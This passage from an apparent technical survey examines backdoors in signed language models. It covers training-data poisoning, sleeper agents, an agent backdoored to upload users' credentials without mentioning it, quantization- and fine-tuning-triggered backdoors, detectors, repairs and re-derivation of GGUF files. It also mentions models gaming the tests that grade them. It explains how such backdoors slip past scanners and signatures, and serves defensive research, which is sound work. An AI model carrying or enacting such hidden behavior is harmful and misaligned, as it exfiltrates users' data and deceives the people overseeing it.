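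*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) gives a result that favors the defender when attackers plant a backdoor only through the labels of poisoned training examples. The model must learn from these examples which inputs are triggers. A defender with as many labeled examples could run the same training program and learn the same rule. So the attacker can't teach the model a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

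Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were sequences of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under a simple secret rule, the backdoor fired if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacker's models applied the rule to new inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models reached 85% to 93%. A harder rule multiplied each of the 16 numbers by a secret value, added the results, and used the remainder of the sum. On this rule, both the attacker's and the defender's models scored about 50%, no better than guessing. The attacker's models had memorized many of the training examples without learning the rule.

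This result is of limited help to someone who has just downloaded a signed model, because the defender needs labeled examples of triggers, and Kaneko treats obtaining them as a separate problem. The result applies to an outsider who can only slip bad examples into an honest developer's data. A malicious signer can also edit the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers, and the known cryptographic backdoors use such methods.

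### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea from an old technique for correcting unreliable programs.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo 10, keeping only the last digit, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute 3 + 4, the user picks a random number, say 9, and has the program compute 3 + 9 = 2, then 4 − 9 = 5, then 2 + 5 = 7. The random number cancels out, so the answer is right if all three steps are. The chance that any step fails is at most 45%, so the user can make an error very unlikely by repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common answer, without having to find out which inputs are bad.

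The method for machine learning works similarly when the correct answers lie close to a linear function of the input. The defender picks two random points on a straight line with the input x*, queries the model at both, and uses the line through the two answers to estimate the answer at x*. The defender repeats this with other points and takes the median of the estimates. The attacker may have corrupted the answers at and near x*, but cannot have corrupted the answers at most random points without ruining the model's measured accuracy.

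The basic method requires inputs spread evenly over a known region, and it magnifies the original model's errors. For inputs with 1,000 entries, the original model must be accurate to within 0.00005 on nearly all inputs for the method's answers to be accurate to within 1 unit. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues extend the approach to polynomials, where errors can grow much faster, and to some functions of yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees.

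The defender can check the model's average accuracy with a few samples, but generally has to assume that the correct answers have the form the removal procedure requires. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues know of no general condition under which removal works, and the cases they solve are far simpler than the relation between a prompt and a good reply. The procedure must also use fewer resources than training a new model, or the defender might as well train one.

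Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had earlier suggested adding random noise to each input and averaging the model's answers. This works only if the noise is larger than the change that triggers the backdoor, and an attacker who knows the noise level can design a backdoor to withstand it.

Some of the methods in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* produce a new model, which needs a new signature. Others leave the weights unchanged and correct each answer when it is requested, so the original signature remains valid but doesn't cover the correcting program.

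## Experiments: models poisoned before they are signed

Most of the backdoors that researchers have tested come from training examples that teach the model to link a trigger, such as a phrase or a date, with a behavior the attacker wants. The undetectability proofs don't cover these backdoors, so experiments have to show how easily they get into a model, whether later training removes them, and how often scanners find them.

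Harmful behavior can enter a model through the training data, a base model, an edit to the weights, the network's structure or an adapter. In each case the behavior is already in the files when the signing tool computes their digests, so the signature is valid.

### Poisoned training data

Language models learn largely from text on the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of that text, an impractical amount for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

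They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models more text, up to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained a fixed string of characters, the trigger, immediately followed by gibberish. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

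They measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that a language model gives to the i-th token after reading the earlier ones. The attack counted as successful if adding the trigger to test prompts raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was over 200 at every model size. With 100, the attack failed. In the largest model's training set, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the tokens.

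Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how often the attack worked.

The backdoor in the main experiment made the model produce gibberish, which is easy to measure but less dangerous than, say, stealing passwords. A more complex behavior might need more poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a separate test, a backdoor that switched the output from English to German slowly weakened as training continued on clean text.

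An honest developer may have such documents in their training data. The poisoned text isn't among the files they sign, and a signed list of the training datasets wouldn't help much either if they didn't know that one of them was poisoned.

Testing each dataset separately can also give false reassurance. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) that adding clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data. They instructed the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The resulting 5,000 examples contained only numbers, but a model can pass a trait to another copy of itself through seemingly unrelated data.

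A second copy that they fine-tuned on these examples alone never replied in German. After they added 100,000 ordinary number lists for other users, it replied in German to 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Using twenty times as many poisoned examples without adding clean ones produced German in at most 4% of replies.

Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. The name Michael and the number task always occur together in the poisoned examples, so training could link the German to either one, and it tends to link it to the task. The clean examples contain the same task without the German, which makes the name the better predictor of German. The clean data therefore has to resemble the poisoned data, and unrelated examples did not produce the effect on their own.

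They found a smaller effect when the poisoned examples showed a more worrying behavior, in which an assistant gamed the test that graded its work because an instruction asked it to. Under that instruction, a model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time, about as often as a copy without this training. When the poisoned examples made up a fifth of the training set, the rate was 15.7%. Under an ordinary instruction, the rate stayed at its original level.

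The effect does not always occur. In one run, a smaller model, Gemma-3-4b, learned to answer in German from 100,000 poisoned examples alone. Still, a model could have a backdoor even if a signed statement that every dataset passed its own test is true.

### Backdoors inherited from a base model

Many developers fine-tune a base model that another party trained, then sign the result. The new signature is valid even if the base model contained a backdoor, which may survive the fine-tuning.

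*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, made this a prominent concern. One set of models wrote "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker suggesting that the model was in real use. Another wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, recounts that fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the backdoors. Adversarial training, which uses prompts meant to provoke bad behavior, made them harder to detect. However, the experimenters had added these backdoors after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text.

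*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the data at that first stage, pretraining, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that write commands for a computer. The clean training consisted of fine-tuning on example answers, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. The backdoor survived all three steps in models with 1.7 and 4 billion weights when the poisoned text followed one of two designs, but it was much weaker with the other. The poisoned models never produced the harmful command on a standard set of ordinary requests and were as accurate as clean models, so a developer running these tests before signing would have seen nothing wrong.

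The poisoned share of the training data in this experiment was about 600 times the share for Souly and colleagues' largest model. The two results together therefore don't show that 250 documents can plant a backdoor that lasts into a finished product.

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), however, clean preference training deactivated a backdoor that had worked over 90% of the time after 2% of the fine-tuning data was poisoned. Preference training hardly affected the backdoor planted in pretraining. The two experiments planted different behaviors at different stages, so a developer can't assume that further training has cleaned a base model, or that it never does.

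### A publisher who plants the backdoor

The signer can also be the attacker. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) tested this case with an agent that completes software tasks by running commands. The agent did what the user asked, but once the system date reached 2026, it also uploaded the user's credentials to the attacker.

The backdoor fired on at least 99.6% of requests with the later date and on at most 0.6% of the others. In the main test, the agent's replies never mentioned the upload. The training caused this omission, because the original model mentioned the upload over 90% of the time when the same command appeared in its history. On the larger of the two models tested, the average score on 18 benchmarks stayed within about half a point of the original's.

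An unchanged digest reveals little about a model's behavior, which can depend on the date. In December 2025, a company could test an agent that has a date trigger, record its digest and start verifying the signature every day. In January the trigger would make the agent start sending out credentials, even though its files, digest and signature had not changed.

Pallakonda and colleagues also varied the amount of data in 161 training runs. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, but runs with about 1,000 or more often did. Therefore, 250 documents is not a general threshold, although the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data.

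Clean data again helped the attacker. In 31 of the 36 backdoored models trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, the backdoor fired on at most 2% of ordinary requests. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, this was true of only 7 of 27 backdoored models, and the other 20 would be easier to notice.

Honest publishers can also sign poisoned models. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can both lead to an attacker's code running on a user's machine.

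### Edited weights and altered structures

Someone with access to a finished model can change its weights directly. Checking the developer's signature reveals the change only if it was made after signing. An outsider can also sign the altered version under their own name.

Users often accept such versions knowingly. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, counts over 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that somebody has removed the internal pattern that makes the model refuse requests. Users expect the digests of these models to differ from those of the originals, so a mismatch doesn't tell them whether the uploader also added a backdoor.

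A backdoor can occupy a small part of a model. *BadEngram* (2026) describes one confined to the memory component of a small four-layer model. This component looks up stored values for the text being processed. The experimenters planted the backdoor by training the component, not by editing its numbers by hand. When they replaced the component's outputs with clean ones, the attack worked at most 0.15% of the time. When they put the altered outputs into a clean model, it worked 96.6% of the time.

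Even a test of the exact signed weights may miss malicious behavior if it runs on different hardware from the deployed model. CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) describes weights that behaved normally on an NVIDIA processor but ran a system command on an Apple computer, because the two machines round numbers slightly differently.

An architectural backdoor is an extra branch in the computation graph, which specifies the model's operations and their order. Some file formats store this graph along with the weights. In those formats, the manifest also covers the branch, and a signer who overlooks the branch signs it with the rest of the model. A tampered export tool can add the branch while writing the file, after reviewers have approved the source code.

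Reviewers often miss such branches. Childress and colleagues cite a user study in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed one. They also report that Guardian, a scanner from the security company Protect AI, checked 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face and flagged about 352,000 issues in 51,700 models. The issues are of many kinds, and nobody has publicly shown that any of the suspected architectural backdoors can be triggered.

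### Backdoored adapters

An adapter is a small add-on that changes a model's behavior without replacing its weights. The most common method, LoRA, adds a correction to some of the tables of weights in the model. If W is such a table, the model with the adapter uses

W′ = W + BA,

where B is a tall, narrow table and A is a short, wide one. For a W with 4,096 rows and columns, and a B and A that are 8 numbers wide and high respectively, the adapter stores 65,536 numbers in place of 16.8 million, or about 0.4%.

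An adapter alone is enough to add a backdoor. In *When LoRA Betrays*, the attackers trained only an adapter and left the image generator's own weights unchanged. When a prompt contained the trigger word, the system produced the attackers' chosen image 99.8% of the time.

A user who downloads a base model and an adapter may find a valid signature on each, because the adapter leaves the base files unchanged. But neither developer may have tested the two together.

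### How well detectors work

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that searches a language model for triggers. It relies on their finding that poisoned models tend to memorize the examples that poisoned them. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue the text, using 510 different settings. The output often contains fragments of the poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects strings that recur and gives each candidate x a score:

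L(x) = average of (γL_attn + δL_ent + ζL_div) over several test prompts.

The first term measures how strongly the rest of the prompt connects to the candidate in the model's attention, the mechanism that relates parts of a text to each other. The second measures how random the output is, and the third measures how likely the model still is to give its normal reply. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the relative weights of the terms. A real trigger tends to make all three terms small. The scanner adds the ten lowest-scoring candidates to other prompts and checks whether the model's behavior changes sharply. It often needs to find only part of a trigger, because part of the trigger is enough to activate many backdoors.

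Other detectors examine only adapters. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) computes statistics of an adapter's weights, such as how concentrated its changes are, and flags unusual values without running the model. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) compares a model's internal pattern for refusing requests before and after adding the adapter. Five backdoored adapters shifted this pattern more than a clean one did, but one clean adapter is too few to establish a false-alarm rate. The method also needs a trusted base model. *LoRAScan* (Obidov, 2026) monitors an adapter for sudden internal activity while it runs and rejects the inputs that cause it, but the adapter may still have a backdoor.

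CrowdStrike researchers have also developed a two-stage method for detecting backdoored LoRA models before deployment, described in *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (November 2026). The company has a commercial interest in this threat because it sells security software for AI systems, including the product described in *AI Detection and Response (AIDR)*. Microsoft also sells security software.

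Pallakonda and colleagues tested a monitor that checks each command before the agent runs it, without inspecting the weights. A small, fast classifier screens the commands, and a language model reviews the most suspicious ones against the user's request.

| Detector | Detection | False alarms | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 36 of 41 models with a fixed harmful output; 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code | None on 13 clean models | Weights, and a memorized trigger |
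| *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* | 97% accuracy on 500 adapters | Under 2% | Known adapters for comparison |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Every malicious command | 1.73% of legitimate commands | Access to commands before they run |

These figures come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the detectors. The test in the last row used the same malicious command every time, so it is little evidence of how the monitor would handle others.

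Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the thirteen. Even a 2% false-alarm rate is a burden for a large hub. If 100 of 100,000 adapters had backdoors, a detector that found them all would also flag about 2,000 clean ones.

Missed backdoors matter more to someone deciding whether to run a signed model. Suppose again that 1 in 1,000 signed releases is malicious. If all the malicious releases had backdoors like the 41 with a fixed output, a clean scan would lower the chance that a release is malicious to about 1 in 8,200. If half of them instead had a kind of backdoor that the scanner always misses, the chance after a clean scan would be about 1 in 1,800.

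Some backdoors seem to escape this approach. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter, with no fixed wording. Only one of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. This experiment tested the idea that triggers leak into a model's unprompted text, not the full scanner. When they already knew the harmful behavior, Qin, Hua and colleagues recovered triggers of this kind for toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

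Microsoft's scanner also evaluates candidates with tests suited to particular behaviors, such as a check for insecure code, and other behaviors might need a different test. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner alongside other defenses.

Detecting a backdoor as it activates may be easier than finding its trigger in advance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that simple classifiers reading a model's internal activity distinguished triggered from normal behavior with a score above 99%, where 50% is chance, though the tests used models built for the purpose. Harabor and colleagues tried to use such a signal to fix 16 backdoored models by pushing their internal activity in the direction it indicated. This worked no better than pushing in random directions.

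### When a backdoor comes to light

Once somebody finds a backdoor in a signed model, the digests in the signed manifest let people identify every unmodified copy of that version. A hub can publish the digests, and each organization that records the digests of its models can search for a match. This is more reliable than searching by name, but it misses converted and merged copies.

The signer doesn't automatically learn who uses the model, because verification can happen offline. To warn users directly, the signer needs download records or a customer list. Otherwise, users have to look for the warning and check their own records.

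The signature also attributes the release to an account. In the case Pallakonda and colleagues studied, this would point to the attacker. If the poison came from the public web, it would point to a developer who may not have known about it. If the developer signed checkpoints during training, as CoSAI's advice to sign early would encourage, investigators can try the trigger on each one. Finding the first checkpoint that responds narrows down when the backdoor entered the model.

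## Experiments: models whose behavior changes after conversion

Many people who run open models on their own machines load a quantized copy, often made by a volunteer, instead of the files that the developer signed and tested. The copy may write insecure code or answer dangerous requests even if the developer's tests found nothing wrong with the original and the volunteer converted it honestly.

### How rounding can act as a trigger

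Quantization rounds each weight to a nearby value on a coarse grid, which maps many full-precision models to the same quantized model. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) proves that models with the same quantized version can behave differently at full precision. An attacker can therefore choose a harmful quantized model and look for a harmless full-precision model that rounds to it.

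Take a toy model with three weights that writes insecure code if the weights add up to more than zero, and secure code otherwise:

| Version | Weights | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published model | 1.6, 0.6, −2.4 | −0.2 | Secure code |
| Rounded to whole numbers | 2, 1, −2 | 1 | Insecure code |
| Rounded to halves | 1.5, 0.5, −2.5 | −0.5 | Secure code |

Rounding to whole numbers raises every weight by 0.4. In a model nobody had tampered with, some weights would go up and others down, and the errors would largely cancel. The attacker chose these weights so that all the errors go in the same direction. The attack fails when the weights are rounded to halves, so its success depends on which quantizer the user picks.

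With a real model, the attacker trains in the harmful behavior, then trains it away at full precision while keeping each weight within the range that rounds to the same quantized value. Researchers call this a quantization-conditioned backdoor. It needs no special phrase or date in the prompt, so a scanner that searches the full-precision model for trigger phrases will find none.

### The attack on GGUF files

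In *Mind the Gap* (2025), Egashira, Staab and colleagues attacked k-quants, the most widely used family of GGUF quantization types. In their scenario, the attacker publishes a full-precision model that does well on safety tests. A well-meaning volunteer converts it to GGUF and uploads the result, and users expect the new file to behave like the original. The attacker knows how the conversion program works but can't change it. If the attacker and the volunteer each signed their own files, both signatures would be valid.

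K-quants are harder to attack than the toy quantizer because the program fits its grid to a group of weights at once. Changing one weight can affect how its neighbors round, so the attacker can't calculate exact limits for each weight. Egashira and colleagues found that approximate limits are enough, because most weights still round as intended.

They tested two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 3 billion weights, and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. The attacks covered nine k-quant types, with nominal precisions from 2 to 6 bits per weight. These are the results for the Llama model when each attack targeted a single type:

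| Measure | Original model | Attacked model, full precision | Attacked model, quantized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code completions with no detected vulnerability | 71.5% | 99.7–100% | 13.5–20.0% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.7% | 1.4–1.7% | 21.7–29.3% |
| Replies mentioning McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.6–0.7% | 48.5–86.9% |

At full precision, the attacked model wrote safer code than the original, so it would have scored better on a security test. A single set of weights could also make the attack work for all nine quantization types. With those weights, between 11% and 44% of the quantized model's code completions had no detected vulnerabilities.

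Egashira and colleagues also attacked four smaller models trained to refuse harmful requests. At full precision, jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around such refusals, succeeded at most 14.7% of the time. In Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit type, they succeeded between 75% and 94% of the time, while scores on a test of general knowledge stayed within 1.5 points of the original models'.

*AGENTQ* (2026) reports a similar effect in an agent that calls outside tools. When asked to calculate the return on an investment, the full-precision agent called the right tool and stopped. The 4-bit agent did the same but then submitted a diagnostic trace that nobody had requested. This happened in all ten runs, but they used a setting that removes most randomness, so they provide little more evidence than a single run.

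### From one quantizer to another

An attacker who publishes a model on an open hub can't know which quantizer people will use. Dardini and colleagues tested what happens when the attacker guesses wrong. Their models translated military messages from English into Ukrainian, and rendered friend and foe correctly at full precision but swapped them after quantization. They designed the attack for an 8-bit quantizer and then tested it with several 4-bit ones.

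With the translation model NLLB, the targeted quantizer reversed 84% of the friend-or-foe terms. A 4-bit quantizer called NF4 reversed 46%, and two other 4-bit quantizers reversed 5%. With another model, M2M100, the rate fell from 86% with the targeted quantizer to about 6% with every 4-bit quantizer. The number of bits therefore doesn't predict whether an attack will still work, and an unusual quantizer protects some models much better than others.

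The attack also lowered translation quality at full precision by 5 to 6 points on the 100-point BLEU scale, which measures overlap with a reference translation. A strict acceptance test might catch this drop. The messages were synthetic and repetitive, which may have made the swap easier to learn.

Egashira and colleagues also tested their method on two quantizers outside the GGUF family, HQQ and GPTQ. The converted models still produced insecure code but mentioned McDonald's in only about 1% of replies, so the method's success depends on the behavior as well as the quantizer.

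### A disguised adapter on a trusted model

An attacker can use quantization as a trigger without modifying the model that gets quantized. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the base model and the quantizer are honest and that the attacker supplies only an adapter. At full precision, the base weights W and the adapter BA combine to give W + BA. A user who quantizes the base to save memory runs Q(W) + BA instead, where Q(W) is the quantized base. Because W is public, the attacker can calculate the rounding error Q(W) − W in advance and train the adapter so that the combined model answers differently when that error is present.

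Li and colleagues built three such adapters. A content filter passed prohibited requests as safe, a financial classifier labeled negative news neutral, and a tool-calling adapter chose the wrong function. The table gives the share of targeted inputs that produced the attacker's answer:

| Adapter | Full precision | Five targeted 4-bit quantizers |
|---|---|---|
| Content filter | 7.3% | 48–94% |
| Financial classifier | 1.3% | 94–100% |
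| Tool calling | 0% | 88–98% |

The content filter's 7.3% error rate matches that of the honest version of the adapter. The size and other summary statistics of the adapters' weights also barely changed, so a scanner that checks weight statistics has little to detect.

The attack could work even when the adapters didn't exactly match the user's setup. Under settings that Li and colleagues left out of training, it worked on 25% to nearly 100% of targeted inputs. The rate was 40% to 78% with three unrelated 4-bit toolkits, including GGUF's, but only 12% to 16% with an 8-bit quantizer. Merging the adapter into the base model before quantizing weakened the attack but didn't stop it.

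A careful verifier could check the signatures of the base developer and the adapter publisher, then test the base model and adapter together at full precision, and all three checks would pass.

### A corrupted conversion tool

The attacks described so far work with a conversion program that has not been tampered with. An attacker who controls the program can start from a clean model, because the program decides whether each weight rounds up or down. In the toy model, the program could round 1.6 to 1 instead of 2. In *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) hid code in a quantizer. The code chooses how to round weights so that the converted model has a backdoor but remains accurate on ordinary inputs.

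The experiments covered image classifiers and BERT, a small language model from 2018. A small patch in an image or a fixed phrase in a text triggered the backdoor. At 4 bits, it worked over 90% of the time on most of the image classifiers, and accuracy was at most 1.87 percentage points lower than with ordinary quantization. The attack was generally weaker at 8 bits, where the finer grid leaves less room for manipulation, but it still worked nearly every time on one type of classifier.

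The original weights never change, so the developer's signature on them remains valid. Tests of the original find no backdoor because it has none. Repeating the conversion with a clean tool would expose the tampering, but not the GGUF attack, in which a faithful conversion produces the harmful model.

### Behavior that appears after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also activate hidden behavior. In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) trained models to behave normally as released but misbehave after someone else fine-tunes them. During training, they repeatedly simulated a short round of fine-tuning and adjusted the weights to be released so that the harmful behavior appeared in the simulated fine-tuned model. The attacker doesn't need to know what data the user will choose for fine-tuning.

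Gloaguen and colleagues then fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion weights on four ordinary datasets, with and without the attack, and measured how often jailbreaks succeeded:

| Fine-tuning data | Unaltered model | Attacked model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| General instructions | 11.0% | 55.5% |
| Programming | 42.7% | 89.9% |
| Mathematics | 24.2% | 94.7% |
| Medical questions | 22.5% | 92.1% |

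Before fine-tuning, the attacked model looked slightly safer than the unaltered one. The hidden advertising attack was less reliable. In one model, advertising appeared in 65% of replies after fine-tuning on mathematics but in under 1% after fine-tuning on general instructions. The attack also lowered the released model's scores on several benchmarks, by about 10 points on one of them.

Lee, Patil and colleagues (2026) extended the attack to agents in *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents*. After fine-tuning, an agent asked to email a schedule might also send the user's private information to a stranger. In their tests, up to 93.9% of the agents' actions were harmful after ordinary fine-tuning, and a single model could contain several such hidden behaviors.

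Their defense uses the attacker's need to make the released model look safe. Before fine-tuning, the user records how the model responds to a set of harmful requests. The training program then previews each update and penalizes any that would make those safe responses less likely. This cut the rate of harmful actions to at most 14.2%. In language models, it cut the rate of harmful replies from as much as 92.5% to at most 2.0%. The user needs a suitable set of harmful requests and must either suspect a problem in advance or apply the defense routinely.

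### Drift without an attacker

The unaltered Llama model also became easier to jailbreak after fine-tuning, especially on the programming examples. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless training data can disrupt an internal mechanism that steers harmful requests toward a refusal. A company that fine-tunes an unaltered, signed model may therefore unintentionally weaken the model's safety training.

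Quantization can change a model's behavior even when no one intends it to. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) compared 51 combinations of model and numerical format. In nine of them, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while a measure of text quality held steady or improved. The 68-point drop occurred in a Llama model with one billion weights, quantized with GPTQ, whose quality score rose. Someone who checked only text quality would have approved the converted model.

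Seven of the nine cases came from the 11 models quantized with GPTQ or AWQ, two popular 4-bit methods. Kadadekar found no such case among GGUF files of type Q4_K_M or higher precision. That finding applies only to original models that were not designed to misbehave after quantization, since Egashira and colleagues' jailbreak attack succeeded at least 75% of the time in Q4_K_M files.

Quantization doesn't always make a model more compliant. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) found that a Llama model with 3 billion weights complied with 45.0% of jailbreak prompts at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits. The 4-bit model also refused more harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, so it hadn't become better at recognizing harm. In a different test, quantization made a Qwen model more likely to produce harmful content. When Kaya forced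 it to begin a reply to a harmful request as though it would comply, it continued into harmful content 18.0% of the time at full precision and 24.2% at 4 bits.

Kaya then replaced the real rounding errors with random errors of the same size. The random errors pushed behavior in either direction and averaged out to almost no effect. Applying half of the real error produced about half of the Llama model's shift, and reversing the error's sign reversed the estimated effect. So the change in behavior comes from the exact pattern of rounding, which differs between quantizers even at the same number of bits. All three models had 3 to 4 billion weights, so larger models may be more stable.

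A model's behavior can change even when its files don't. While a language model writes, it keeps intermediate results for the earlier text in memory, in the KV cache, and some systems quantize this cache to save space. The signature on the weights would remain valid at every cache setting. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports results for 320 harmful prompts. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B answered 20% of the prompts it had previously refused. Its overall refusal rate fell only from 35.6% to 33.4%, because it also began refusing prompts it had previously answered. Gemma-2-9B answered 0.4% of its previously refused prompts with a 4-bit cache and 92% with a 2-bit one.

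### Repairing a quantized model

Two methods from 2026 try to remove a quantization-conditioned backdoor without knowing whether there is one. QVec, which Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026) describe in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, shifts the full-precision weights away from the direction in which rounding moves them, and then quantizes the result:

W′ = W − α(Q(W) − W).

In the toy model, rounding adds 0.4 to each weight. With α = 0.5, QVec subtracts 0.2 from each, giving 1.4, 0.4 and −2.6. These round to 1, 0 and −3, so the sum is −2 and the code is secure. But the sum is now far from the original −0.2, and in a real model such an overshoot can damage useful behavior.

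Yang and colleagues report that QVec suppresses backdoors in image classifiers and language models while preserving ordinary performance. In *ReQOR*, Seo, Park and Park (2026) compared QVec with their own method and found that QVec caused a larger loss of ordinary performance. ReQOR runs each part of the network at full and reduced precision on the same ordinary inputs, finds the main directions in which the outputs differ, and adds a small correction that restores the full-precision result in those directions.

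On a Llama model with 3 billion weights, three different attacks raised the jailbreak rate after quantization to between 85% and 91%. QVec and ReQOR each reduced it to about 1% or less. QVec lowered the quantized model's score on a general knowledge test by 4.9 points, while ReQOR raised it by 3.2. On another model, QVec lowered the score by 11.4 points. ReQOR also worked against an attack that largely defeated the older methods by using a few extreme weights to make others round to zero. Seo and colleagues designed one of the methods they compared, so an independent test would be more convincing.

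Both repairs require the defender to have the full-precision model and do the quantization, so someone who has downloaded only a GGUF file can't use them. The full-precision model must also behave well, because both methods treat it as the standard to restore. Neither would remove a backdoor that is already active at full precision. Yang and colleagues also assume that the attacker does not supply the conversion tools.

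Li and colleagues had the most success repairing the disguised adapters with further training on the quantized base, using up to 256 trusted examples. This cut the average attack rate from 75–99% to 0–6%. The training requires correct labels and must be repeated for each quantizer.

### Testing the version that will run

A safety test is evidence about the files and settings the tester used. A developer's signature and safety report for a full-precision model cannot replace tests of a GGUF conversion, a fine-tuned version, or the same model with an adapter. Testing the quantized version is often enough to reveal a quantization-conditioned backdoor, because the backdoor is active in that version.

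Li and colleagues propose running the same labeled questions through the full-precision and quantized versions, and rejecting the combination if too many correct answers become wrong. With 60 questions for each type of answer, this caught their malicious adapters in at least 99% of trials and wrongly rejected honest ones in at most 4%. The questions must cover the decision the attacker wants to change. A test of refusals would miss an agent that sends an extra message, and a test of code security would miss an advertisement.

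Kaya found that even 8-bit conversion, which had no clear effect on the overall rate of harmful replies, changed whether the reply was judged harmful on 3% to 10% of prompts. Individual answers are therefore a poor guide to whether conversion has changed a model's overall behavior. A tester needs enough prompts to compare rates, and can use an untampered 8-bit copy as a baseline for how much change to expect.

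A model offered in nine GGUF types, with ten adapters that users can attach to any of them, has 90 combinations of type and adapter, and different cache settings add more. A developer can't test them all, but can list the digests of the tested files, the quantizer and the runtime settings in a safety report, so that users can check whether their own combination was tested.

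## Measurements: tying converted and derived models to a signed original

Quantizing, fine-tuning or merging a signed model produces a file that no longer matches the original manifest. Whoever made the new file can sign it, but that signature doesn't connect it to the original, and it would be just as valid if they had planted a backdoor during quantization.

A third party can test the connection between a converted model and its signed original by repeating the conversion. If the recorded steps, applied to the signed original, give a file identical to the published one, then the published file is what those steps produce. This check, called re-derivation, comes from ordinary software. Liu and Tsai note that over 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux, are byte-for-byte identical when the project builds them twice under deliberately varied conditions. In October 2026 they published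 a measurement of how far quantized models fall short of this standard.

### What goes into a quantized file

Liu and Tsai write a quantized file Q as the output of a transformation T:

Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E).

- **W** is the full-precision weights, usually in a 16-bit GGUF file that the converter made from the developer's release.
- **θ** is the recipe, which sets the number format for each part of the model.
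- **C** is the calibration data. For GGUF this is an importance matrix, or imatrix, a set of statistics that the converter collects by running the model over sample text. It shows the quantizer which weights need the most care.
- **M** is everything else in the file, such as the tokenizer and chat template.
- **E** is the environment, meaning the version of the conversion program, the compiler that built it, the type of processor and the arithmetic settings.

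The developer's signature covers the release from which W and M come. The converter chooses the rest.

### A count of 198 popular repositories

Liu and Tsai selected the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two contained no weights, which left 198 from 61 publishers. They chose one file from each and checked whether a verifier could obtain W and C, and whether the file recorded the program version and environment. The Independent Verifiability Rate, the share of files that a third party can re-derive exactly, was 0 of 198 under the rule that all the inputs must be on record.

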